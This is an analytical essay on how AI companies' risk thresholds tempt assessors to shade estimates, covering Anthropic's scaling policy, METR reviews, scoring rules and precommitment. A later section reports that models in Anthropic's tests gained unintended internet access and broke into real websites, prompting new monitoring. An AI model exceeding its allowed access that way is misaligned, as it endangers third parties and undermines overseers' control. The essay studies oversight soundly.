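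Much of the opportunity to shade an estimate comes before any verdict, such as when a company sets the threshold for a warning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a trial in which experts with doctorates used the model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18 as an important warning sign. After further analysis and advice from experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the obstacles to carrying out a protocol in a laboratory. This made the warning harder to trigger. Participants averaged 6.6 errors, so the change did not affect the result, and the reason for it may well be sound. But outsiders cannot easily tell a sound revision from a convenient one when the company making it would also bear the consequences of a warning.

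### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic had largely run out of tests for the automation of AI research. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the limits below which the company could easily rule out AI R&D-4, its threshold for a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 of its technical staff whether three months of improvements to tools and scaffolding (software that lets a model act and work in steps) could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for such a researcher.

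Eleven people answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with a yes, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to the company, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as 0 out of 16.

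METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the questionnaire, which Anthropic had not published. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic had put "ASL 4" in the title, told staff at the start that their answers would be a main input in ruling that level in or out, and used a heading for the key table that referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could nudge people towards low answers, and that employees might feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them.

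METR classed the wording and the follow-ups as minor issues and the answer scale as a significant one. This ranking seems right, because if all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the survey result would still have been 0 out of 16. Such a result is almost useless to a company that must act unless it can rule a danger out. Zvi Mowshowitz made the same objection in *Claude Opus 4.6* when the system card appeared, arguing that someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the model meets the threshold has not ruled it out. He also asked how many people would have had to say yes. Anthropic had not set a number in advance, but it expected a model past the threshold to receive "many" affirmative answers.

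The follow-ups could bias the count even if nobody felt any pressure. Suppose that 4 of 16 people think the model meets the threshold, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The form shows six yeses, three of them mistaken. If the company questions only those six people, it corrects the three mistakes and ends with three yeses, but it never contacts the person who wrongly answered no. The follow-up is still worth doing, because three is closer than six to the true figure of four, but it leaves the count too low. Contacting all 16 would have avoided this and required ten more messages.

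Anthropic's count was also wrong. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) reports that the company counted one missing response as a negative. One of the five never directly said that the model fell short, and Anthropic assumed this person had been answering a different question. The correct count was fifteen answers below 50% and one person who had not directly answered. METR dropped this criticism from a second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

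Anthropic seems to have been right that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but the survey it relied on could not support that conclusion. METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in the original Risk Report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own evaluations of the model and because several months of public use had produced no credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated any risky field of science.

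Haste and the habit of asking for a verdict instead of a probability may explain the survey's faults better than the consequences of crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold do. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought that Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required a temporary halt. But under the policy in force at the time, a model past AI R&D-4 needed only ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic had already promised such a report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, whatever the assessment. Concluding that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold would have been embarrassing and would have brought AI R&D-5 closer, but it would not have stopped the launch. The pressure that Karnofsky described concerned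 thresholds with much more burdensome consequences.

### What it costs to shade a forecast

A company might try to get honest estimates by paying its assessors for accuracy. A scoring rule sets a forecaster's payment or penalty based on her forecast and what happens. The rule is strictly proper if she expects to do best only by reporting exactly what she believes.

The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* and reports *q* expects a penalty of

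p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on her report. The second is zero only if *q* equals *p*, so the rule is strictly proper.

Now suppose that there is a trigger at 35% and she believes 40%. Reporting 34.9% raises her expected penalty by 0.051², or about 0.0026, from the 0.24 she would expect if she were honest. If setting off the trigger would hurt her more than that extra 0.0026, perhaps through a lost bonus, a delayed project or an unpleasant meeting, she does better to report 34.9%.

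Because of the squared term, reporting a number slightly different from one's true belief changes the expected score very little. If the private loss from setting off the trigger is *c*, in the same units as the score, everyone whose belief lies between the trigger and √*c* above it does better by reporting just under the trigger. With a trigger of 35%, a loss of 0.01 is enough to make everyone with a belief between 35% and 45% do this. A reader who knows about the incentive and sees a report of 34.9% learns only that the forecaster's belief is somewhere in that range.

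Larger payments narrow the range, but slowly. Suppose setting off the trigger costs the forecaster $1000. The company would have to multiply the Brier score by $10 million to keep her within one percentage point of the truth, because one percentage point squared is one ten-thousandth.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes compensating an expert for what she would lose by reporting honestly. In its example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if the chance of rain is below some threshold and otherwise rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, or gets a small kickback, so she has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. The mayor can design a payment which, added to the forecaster's private gain from the decision, gives the same total as a proper scoring rule, so that she does best by reporting honestly.

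To do this exactly, the mayor has to know the forecaster's stake. Suppose that the mayor's counterpart at an AI company pays 0.01 to anyone whose report sets off the 35% trigger. If the true private cost is 0.02, half of it remains uncompensated, and people who believe the risk is as high as 45% still gain by reporting a figure below the trigger. If the true cost is zero, people who believe anything above 25% gain by raising a false alarm. Boutilier derives general limits on how far reports can stray when the decision maker knows the stake only roughly, and shows that these limits are tighter when the score is more sharply curved near the threshold. An AI researcher's stake may include shares, promotion, friendships and a conviction that a less careful rival will get there first, and nobody is likely to estimate its total value to within 0.01.

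### When the measure prevents the harm

A forecast that an AI model will be misused can trigger safeguards that prevent the misuse, which makes it hard to tell whether the forecast was right. A rain forecast doesn't have this problem, because the mayor's decision doesn't affect whether it rains.

Suppose that the chance of a serious attack is 40% without safeguards and 4% with them, and that a forecast of 35% or more triggers the safeguards. No forecast can then be accurate, because any forecast below 35% leaves the chance at 40% and any other reduces it to 4%. A forecaster who cares only about her Brier score does best by reporting exactly 35%, even though that matches neither probability, because an attack is easier to predict once the safeguards have made it unlikely.

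The natural fix is to ask for two conditional forecasts, one of how likely an attack is if the company adds safeguards and one of how likely it is if the company does not. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets based on this idea. Traders bet on the results of each action, the decision maker takes the action that looks best, and the market cancels all bets on the actions not taken. In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that such a market can reward dishonesty.

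*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever the market considers more likely to make a profit. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar has only a 1/3 chance. If she reports this honestly, the company chooses wind and the market cancels the bets on solar. She then earns nothing, because she didn't change the wind forecast. If she instead claims that wind is certain to fail, the company chooses solar, and she earns an expected 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, even though she believes wind is the better investment.

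Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honest reporting strictly the best strategy only if every action has some chance of being taken, whatever the forecasts. Otherwise, two traders who disagree only about an action that will never be taken face the same incentives, and at least one of them has no reason to report her real belief. There are exceptions with a single expert, but they are rare. To give every action a chance, the decision maker must choose by lottery, and then divide the score for the chosen action by the probability of choosing it. If the company builds the less promising plant one time in a hundred, it multiplies the score for that forecast by a hundred. On average, the trader gets the score she would have got if the company had tried every option and checked every forecast.

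Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. Students will prepare evenly only if the assistant might mark any question and gives correspondingly more weight to questions that are less likely to be marked.

A lottery may be tolerable for a solar plant, but not for a dangerous model. In the release case, with a 5% credence that the model is dangerous, guarded release has an expected utility of 1.65 and unguarded release −40.5. A lottery that releases the model unguarded one time in a hundred lowers expected utility by about 0.42, a quarter of the value of guarded release. If the lottery selected unguarded release, the company would also have to go through with it after everyone had agreed that the model needed safeguards. Without the lottery, however, forecasts that lead to caution are never tested. If one assessor puts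 the chance of disaster from an unguarded release at 40% and another puts it at 95%, both forecasts lead to safeguards, and nobody finds out which was closer.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists safer ways to settle a forecast, such as scoring people on a proxy or on something that becomes known before the decision. The wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues is one example. Its participants used models without the usual classifiers, so the experts who overestimated how many novices would finish the core tasks were wrong regardless of the safeguards companies applied to the public versions. A company could score its assessors on trials of this kind without exposing anyone to an unguarded release. It would learn who forecasts laboratory trials well, which is some evidence of who forecasts attacks well. However, an assessor could still forecast the trial honestly and then bias the estimate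 of what it implies about attacks.

### Asking for a recommendation

A company that is unwilling to randomize its decisions can ask its expert for less information. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an action and predicts its results, and a decision maker who always follows the recommendation. They prove that a payment scheme can strictly reward the expert for honesty only about which action is best and its expected utility.

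If the scheme also pays for accuracy about other features of the outcome, the expert has a reason to recommend the action whose outcome is easiest to predict. Suppose the best action could lead to any of ten outcomes with equal probability, while a poor one leads to a single bad outcome for certain. An expert paid by a version of the Brier score in which higher is better expects 1 for recommending the poor action and 0.1 for recommending the best.

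The schemes that do work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. If the price rises with each share, she buys until it equals what she thinks a share is worth, so her purchase reveals her estimate of the project's expected utility. An expert who recommends guarded release at a credence of 5% would stop at a price of 1.65. If there are only two possible outcomes, the company can calculate her probability of danger from that price. With several kinds of harm it can't, because many combinations of probabilities give the same expected utility. The company must also bar experts from betting against the project, because they could then profit by recommending something bad.

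AI companies already pay many of their staff partly in shares, but company shares don't reflect all the effects of a release, because strangers bear most of the harm. They give an assessor a stake in the gain of 10 but only in the small part of the −1000 that comes back to the company as lawsuits and lost business. By Oesterheld and Conitzer's result, this should make her recommend what is best for shareholders. To correct this, her shares would have to fall in value with the strangers' losses. Legal liability has this effect only until the company is bankrupt, and the losses from a catastrophe would exceed that limit.

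A decision maker can partly avoid this limit if one action is always better than another by at least some known margin. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that the decision maker can then reward the expert mainly for the utility achieved and add an accuracy bonus too small to change the recommendation. But a well-chosen trigger sits at the break-even point, where the two actions are equally good and the margin is zero. The method therefore can't be used there, even though that is where a forecaster is most tempted to shade the estimate.

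### Independent assessors

The simplest remedy is to assign the estimate to people who would not bear the burden of responding to an alarm. In its review of the survey, METR checked Anthropic's reasoning. In a pilot exercise in February and March 2026, METR made the assessment itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside the four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

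An outside assessor has no launch to protect, but one who hopes for access to the next model has a private reason to avoid giving offence. By the calculation above, even a weak reason is enough to move an estimate that is already close to the trigger. METR, for example, depended on Anthropic for the questionnaire and for summaries of the follow-ups. Anthropic could also veto publication of the review, although it required no redactions and let METR say publicly that a review was under way. METR wants companies' control over future reviews to cover only sensitive details. METR was still willing to call the evidence inadequate, which suggests that fear of giving offence did not weigh much in this case. Assessors whose funding or reputation depends on finding dangers may have the opposite bias.

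Time is a more practical obstacle. METR received the supporting documents on 6 March and published on 8 May, about three months after Opus 4.6 went on sale. It was persuaded partly because nothing had gone wrong in the meantime, which nobody could have known at launch. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model before release, but Mowshowitz notes that it had an early version for three working days. An independent estimate that arrives after the launch can correct the record and make the next assessment more careful, but it comes too late for a trigger that is supposed to hold back the launch.

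### Finer scales

METR recommended adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting staff write any percentage. Either change would be easy and would have helped a great deal. An employee who thought the chance was 20% could honestly tick "unlikely", but on the finer scale she could support a rule-out only by giving a number she did not believe. Readers with different break-even points could also apply them to the answers.

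People still have a reason to shade their answers on a finer scale, however, and they may be unable to make the distinctions it requires. METR doubts that staff can accurately judge how AI affects their own work, partly because of its earlier research with software developers. It is especially sceptical of respondents' guesses about what a model could do with better tools than they have tried.

Low probabilities also need a different scoring rule. In the release case, a flagged model had a 1.8% chance of being dangerous, and the trigger for safeguards was about 0.33%. A forecaster who believes 1.8% but reports 0.3% understates the danger by a factor of six, yet adds only about 0.0002 to her expected Brier penalty. That is less than a tenth of what she would add by reporting 34.9% when she believes 40%. The logarithmic rule, which is also strictly proper, penalizes her by the negative logarithm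 of the probability she gave to whatever happened. Under that rule, understating 1.8% as 0.3% adds about three times as much to her expected penalty as understating 40% as 34.9% (0.017 against 0.0056, using natural logarithms). A company that wants honest estimates of rare disasters should prefer the logarithmic rule, provided that the company has something observable to score.

### Graded consequences

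The temptation is strongest when one extra percentage point brings on the whole cost of a measure. Suppose instead that the burden rises steadily with the reported probability, so that the forecaster's private cost is *kq*. She then minimises (q − p)² + kq, and her best report is

q = p − k/2

With a single trigger at 35% and a private cost of 0.01, reports could fall as much as ten percentage points below beliefs. If the company spreads the same 0.01 evenly over the scale from 0 to 100%, every report falls by half a point. A reader who knows *k* can add the half point back, but can't reconstruct the beliefs behind a cluster of reports at 34.9%. Splitting the cost across a few triggers also helps. Four well-separated triggers with a private cost of 0.0025 each would tempt people to underreport only if their beliefs were within five points above one of the triggers.

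A shift of half a percentage point matters more when probabilities are very small. It turns every credence below 0.5% into a report of zero, including any near 0.33%, the level at which the release case calls for safeguards. For dangers this unlikely, the company would have to make the first steps even less burdensome or raise the reward for accuracy.

Some frameworks already begin with a step that is easy to take. When a Google DeepMind model reaches an alert threshold, the company first investigates, which is much less burdensome than withholding the model. Anthropic went further with its sabotage reports. It promised one for every stronger frontier model, so that duty did not depend on whether its staff thought the model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold.

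A pause is harder to divide into steps, though a company can restrict a model to fewer customers, slow its training or delay a launch by weeks. Protection against theft by a state may be of little use until nearly all of it is in place. Small steps also lose some of the force of a public commitment to a definite standard, which Karnofsky credited with getting departments with other priorities to help build the ASL-3 classifiers. Grading works best for measures that do some good at every level of effort, such as monitoring, and worst for the expensive, all-or-nothing measures that create the strongest pressure to shade the estimate.

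## Reporting risk without a fixed consequence

Around 1980, critics of US regulators complained that agencies were adjusting their estimates of cancer risk to fit the rules they wanted to write. Some proposed that a separate scientific body make the estimates. Congress asked for a study, and in 1983 a National Research Council committee published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, known as the Red Book. The report distinguished risk assessment, which estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, from risk management, which weighs that estimate against costs, technical options and politics to choose a response. It advised agencies to keep the two conceptually distinct but not to put them in separate organisations, because assessors and regulators need to talk to each other.

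The committee also accepted that assessors must make some choices that scientific evidence can't settle, such as how to extrapolate from large doses in rats to small doses in people. It called these choices "risk assessment policy" and wanted agencies to settle them in general guidelines rather than case by case.

In 2009, another committee of the Council reconsidered the arrangement in *Science and Decisions*. It kept the distinction between assessing and managing risk, and insisted that managers should not influence the results of assessments. But some assessments had taken more than a decade, and many were of little use to the people who had to decide. The committee worried that estimates kept too separate from a decision could become irrelevant to it, so it recommended starting from the options. Managers and assessors would first work out which responses were possible, and assessors would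 then estimate how much risk each would remove.

In February 2026, Anthropic further separated its risk estimates from its decisions. Under version 3 of its RSP, the company can raise its estimate of some dangers without having to add any safeguards, whereas a graded trigger attaches some burden to every estimate.

### What version 3 changed

Version 3 drops the general promise to pause when required safeguards are not ready. Anthropic justifies the change by a collective action problem. If one developer stops to improve its safeguards while others carry on with weaker ones, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. (Karnofsky's concern about pressure on assessors was a further reason.)

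The old promise to pause was already conditional, although many readers took it to be binding and Anthropic did not correct them. GovAI found that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

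Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, has a table of four thresholds. For each one, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI can help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
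| AI can replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons | Extend such protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detection | Show the same for well-resourced groups, which probably requires security against theft by states |
| Companies rely heavily on AI that could sabotage their work | Describe the AI's abilities, its tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk | Show that AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
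| AI can automate or dramatically accelerate research | Complete projects on security, logging, alignment testing and attacks on its own safeguards, and publish reports that an outsider reviews | Show that state-backed users, malicious insiders and the AI itself are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

In the right-hand column, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" for safety, and it no longer lists controls for future models. It says it cannot promise to meet this standard alone, although it expects to keep meeting it for known weapons and for sabotage.

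Anthropic sets out its goals for improving the safeguards in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic publishes them and grades its own progress. It says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it failed to reach them. The idea is to keep the pressure of a public deadline without a penalty so large that staff would avoid admitting a problem.

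Anthropic publishes its estimates in Risk Reports every three to six months. Each report covers the models on sale and any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research are significantly greater than those covered in earlier reports. For each danger, the company estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards and discusses whether a threshold has been crossed. It must then explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and any decision to go ahead. Like the Red Book's committee, Anthropic has therefore distinguished assessing risk from deciding what to do about it without giving the two tasks to different organisations.

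### Where a pause survives

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, which depend on its competitors as well as its own models. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay until it can do so or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it must match their overall caution and delay until it does. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it where the cost is comparable, but won't necessarily delay.

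These conditions are hard to meet because Anthropic would have to know what rivals are about to build, or how well they guard models that nobody outside has seen. If it lacks clear evidence, neither promise applies. Doubt had the opposite effect under the rule-out standard. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves that decision to its judgement at the time.

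### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that one actor adds, given the risks that others impose anyway. Suppose ten developers each independently create a 1% chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If one developer stops, it falls to 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6%. Each developer can truthfully say that its marginal risk is only 0.9 percentage points and that most of the danger would remain without it.

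The marginal figure is the right input to a single company's expected-utility calculation, which compares what happens if the company acts with what happens if it doesn't. A government that can restrain all ten developers needs the 9.6% figure, which a company would leave out if it published only its marginal risk.

The RSP in effect requires both figures. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it contributes little to the total. If it judges the absolute risk across the industry to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must also describe its competitors' abilities and safeguards, the benefits of doing so, and what it has done to alert the public and press for regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's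 public mission, must both approve the report.

Anthropic defines marginal risk by reference to the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. Calling those risks unavoidable assumes that Anthropic's own conduct does not affect them. In Mowshowitz's account of the August report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company concedes that its conduct does affect them: other developers train on the outputs of its models, use Claude in their own research, pick up its ideas, and attract investment because it has shown what is possible. Suppose that, without Anthropic, each of the other nine developers would pose a 0.9% risk instead of 1%. The total would then fall to about 7.8% if Anthropic stopped, and its marginal risk would be 1.7 points, nearly twice the figure that treats the others as fixed. The size of this effect is unknown, but a marginal analysis that leaves it out is biased in the company's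 favour.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of 14 August covers the company's models and activities up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic thought its detailed arguments would probably still support "very low", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

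Anthropic had good reason to be less certain about its monitoring. In its own tests, models had gained unintended access to the internet and broken into real websites three times. According to Mowshowitz, the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

The RSP required no response to the new rating beyond the third row's obligation to describe the risk, which Anthropic had just done. Axios reports that the company was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic did announce that it had no plans to release "Model 2", an internal model somewhat more capable than its best public one. That decision may not have resulted from the higher rating. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never intends to sell, and staff were already using Model 2 heavily for coding and for generating data.

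Restrictions followed the incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, dated 31 August, reports that Anthropic paused the riskier environments in which unreleased models learn by trial and error. The pause lasted several weeks while the company built a new classifier to detect misbehaviour, and some environments stayed closed after that. Anthropic also extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, so the pause probably began before the Risk Report came out. The company seems to have acted because something had gone wrong, and no one had to declare a threshold crossed first. The same events then changed its rating.

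Anthropic was also unusually frank in the report about failures that could only embarrass it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filtering that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The classifiers skipped chats from about 50,000 people whom vendors had hired to give feedback on the models, because the chats were labeled for internal use. In the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic retroactively raised a February rating from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a training error that it had found after the reporting period ended, though it could have waited for the next report. Mowshowitz had doubted that these reports would be worth much and now says he was wrong.

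This is the best evidence so far that separating estimates from consequences encourages candour, though it is only one report, and nobody knows how much the company left out. The ratings are also hard to use because, as Mowshowitz points out, "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definitions. He would be inclined to choose "medium". A reader who learns that the risk rose from "very low" to "low" can't tell whether it passed the release case's break-even point of 0.33% or any other threshold.

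### Rewording the research threshold

If AI can automate AI research, other dangers from AI may arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. Anthropic has found it hard to define when this begins. According to GovAI, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher and kept only the threshold for a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Anthropic revised the definition in April (version 3.1) and again in July (version 3.4).

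The July text gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is "dramatic acceleration", for which:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, compared both with the rate it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help;
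- it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that a continuing trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. Because progress multiplies, this squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, or nine times the "effective" scale, so a year at double the rate brings 9², or 81 times. In the August report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Anthropic described the danger it fears most as an effective increase of 10³ to 10¹⁰ times within a year, and called its threshold a potential early warning. With the same baseline of nine, 10³ requires about 3.1 times the normal rate (log 1000 ÷ log 9) and 10¹⁰ about 10.5 times. A company can therefore cross the threshold before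 its progress reaches the range Anthropic fears most.

The July revision settled how to treat a case in which progress would have slowed sharply without AI but kept its old speed with AI's help. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, even though AI would be contributing a great deal, because the trend might continue rather than accelerate. That reasoning is sound if the threshold is a warning of runaway acceleration. The revision also made the threshold harder to reach, a few weeks before Anthropic had to report whether it had reached it.

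"Observe or expect" covers two kinds of evidence. A company can observe a doubling only after enough time has passed to measure it, and by then the acceleration is well under way. It can expect one much sooner, but the policy does not specify how confident it has to be. The result can also depend on what "expect" means. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a later estimate by METR as roughly double the earlier rate, with a range from about 1.3 to 3. If that range holds 95% of the probability and is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the median is just under 2 and the mean is just over 2. The threshold would then be met if "expect" refers to the mean, but not if it means "think more likely than not".

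### Low risk, and a threshold perhaps crossed

In August Anthropic reported that it had not met the threshold, though Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) notes the company's growing uncertainty. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report that METR read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

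METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also called it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is an early warning and catastrophe requires much more than a doubling. Under the old policy, Anthropic's staff would have found it much harder to entertain both.

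The terms of outside review had also changed within a few weeks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though the company made no redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared much more of its data and could redact non-public information. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

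Some readers drew a stronger conclusion than the reviewers did. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that the threshold had probably been crossed already. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. She explains that doubling the overall rate of progress requires a larger speed-up in research labour. Computing power is growing at its usual rate, so software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double progress overall. Software research depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, research output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up four to nine times. Because easy discoveries run out, she guesses that the required speed-up is about ten times. Anthropic staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times, but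 self-reports are weak evidence, and the equal weights are a simplifying assumption.

Anthropic's position changed within eight days. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November as part of its plan to sell shares to the public, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a second amendment, filed on 10 November, in which Anthropic had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. Yet in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

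Zinner thinks both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The text of the RSP supports this, because the dramatic acceleration route concerns the pace of progress, and a company can expect that pace to double before any finished model shows it. The word "expect" therefore made the November determination possible.

The consequences of the determination are less clear. The projects on security, logging and alignment are tied to the threshold itself, and Anthropic had said it planned to complete them by the time models reached it. In August Mowshowitz judged that the company was not close to completing them all, and its protection of model weights was still at ASL-3, which does not cover attacks by states. But a model counts as "highly capable" only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold, and Anthropic had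 just concluded that Mythos 5.2 did not. The promise to delay if Anthropic is in the lead also covers a model that it "will imminently develop", so expecting to develop a highly capable model might be enough to trigger the promise. Even then, the company would need clear evidence that no competitor was close behind.

The determination is some evidence of candour, but the policy may not fully explain it. US law makes a company liable for material omissions in a prospectus, so Anthropic had a strong reason, unrelated to the RSP, to disclose a crossing to investors. Although declaring a crossing would once have risked a long pause, omitting it from the prospectus now carried more legal risk than including it.

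### The argument for precommitment

A company that sets a trigger in advance can protect itself from its own later judgement. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a government that does not want people to build houses on a flood plain and announces that it will not build dams there. But once the houses exist, building dams will be the best policy, and people who foresee this build the houses anyway. The government could avoid this problem if it could bind itself not to build dams. Similarly, investors who expect an AI company to abandon its promise to pause will fund the data centres and contracts that make a pause ruinous.

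The release case shows the value of precommitment when decision-makers may later be tempted to abandon their original values. Suppose the company's founders give strangers' losses their full weight, but executives under commercial pressure will later give them only a tenth. In the executives' table, the harms are −100 and −10 instead of −1000 and −100, so the break-even point for safeguards rises from 0.33% (3/903) to about 3.2% (3/93). If a test then raises the credence in danger to 1.8%, the founders would want safeguards, but the executives would release the model without them. By the founders' values, guarded release is worth about 5.1 and unguarded release about −8.2, so a binding trigger for safeguards improves the expected outcome by 13.3.

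Triggers can also be wrong. In the earlier example, where the test turns out to flag half of all safe models, a flag raises the credence to only 0.18%. Release without safeguards is then worth about 8.2 and release with them 6.8, so following the trigger loses 1.4. If executives who aren't tempted would choose correctly, the company should bind itself to the safeguards unless a faulty trigger is nearly ten times as likely as temptation.

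The balance changes if no adequate safeguards exist and the trigger requires a delay, which has a value of 0. A binding delay improves the outcome by 8.2 at a credence of 1.8% and worsens it by 8.2 at 0.18%, so binding is worthwhile only if temptation is more likely than a faulty trigger. Version 3 is roughly in line with this result, since Anthropic kept its firm promise on existing safeguards and dropped the general promise to pause. But the result depends heavily on the stakes. If the harm from unguarded release were −10,000, delay would be right even at 0.18%, and a faulty trigger would do no damage. People who believe that advanced AI could kill everyone can therefore favour a binding pause without claiming that anyone can define the threshold well.

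The history of the RSP shows that faulty triggers are common. In the first version, a model that could copy itself and survive on its own would have required ASL-3 safeguards. By October 2024, Anthropic no longer thought the capability levels it had specified justified those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a prompt for further testing. It also revised the research threshold twice in the five months after version 3.0. A company bound to its first definitions would have had to implement measures its staff no longer believed in.

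Temptation is harder to document, but there is some evidence of it. Staff at one company felt pressure to find that models fell short of the most burdensome thresholds, and the company later reported an acceleration of 1.97 as "not yet" a factor of two. These facts suggest that executives with full discretion will tend to interpret close cases in ways that let work continue, though neither shows that anyone acted in bad faith.

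### When a bad report changes nothing

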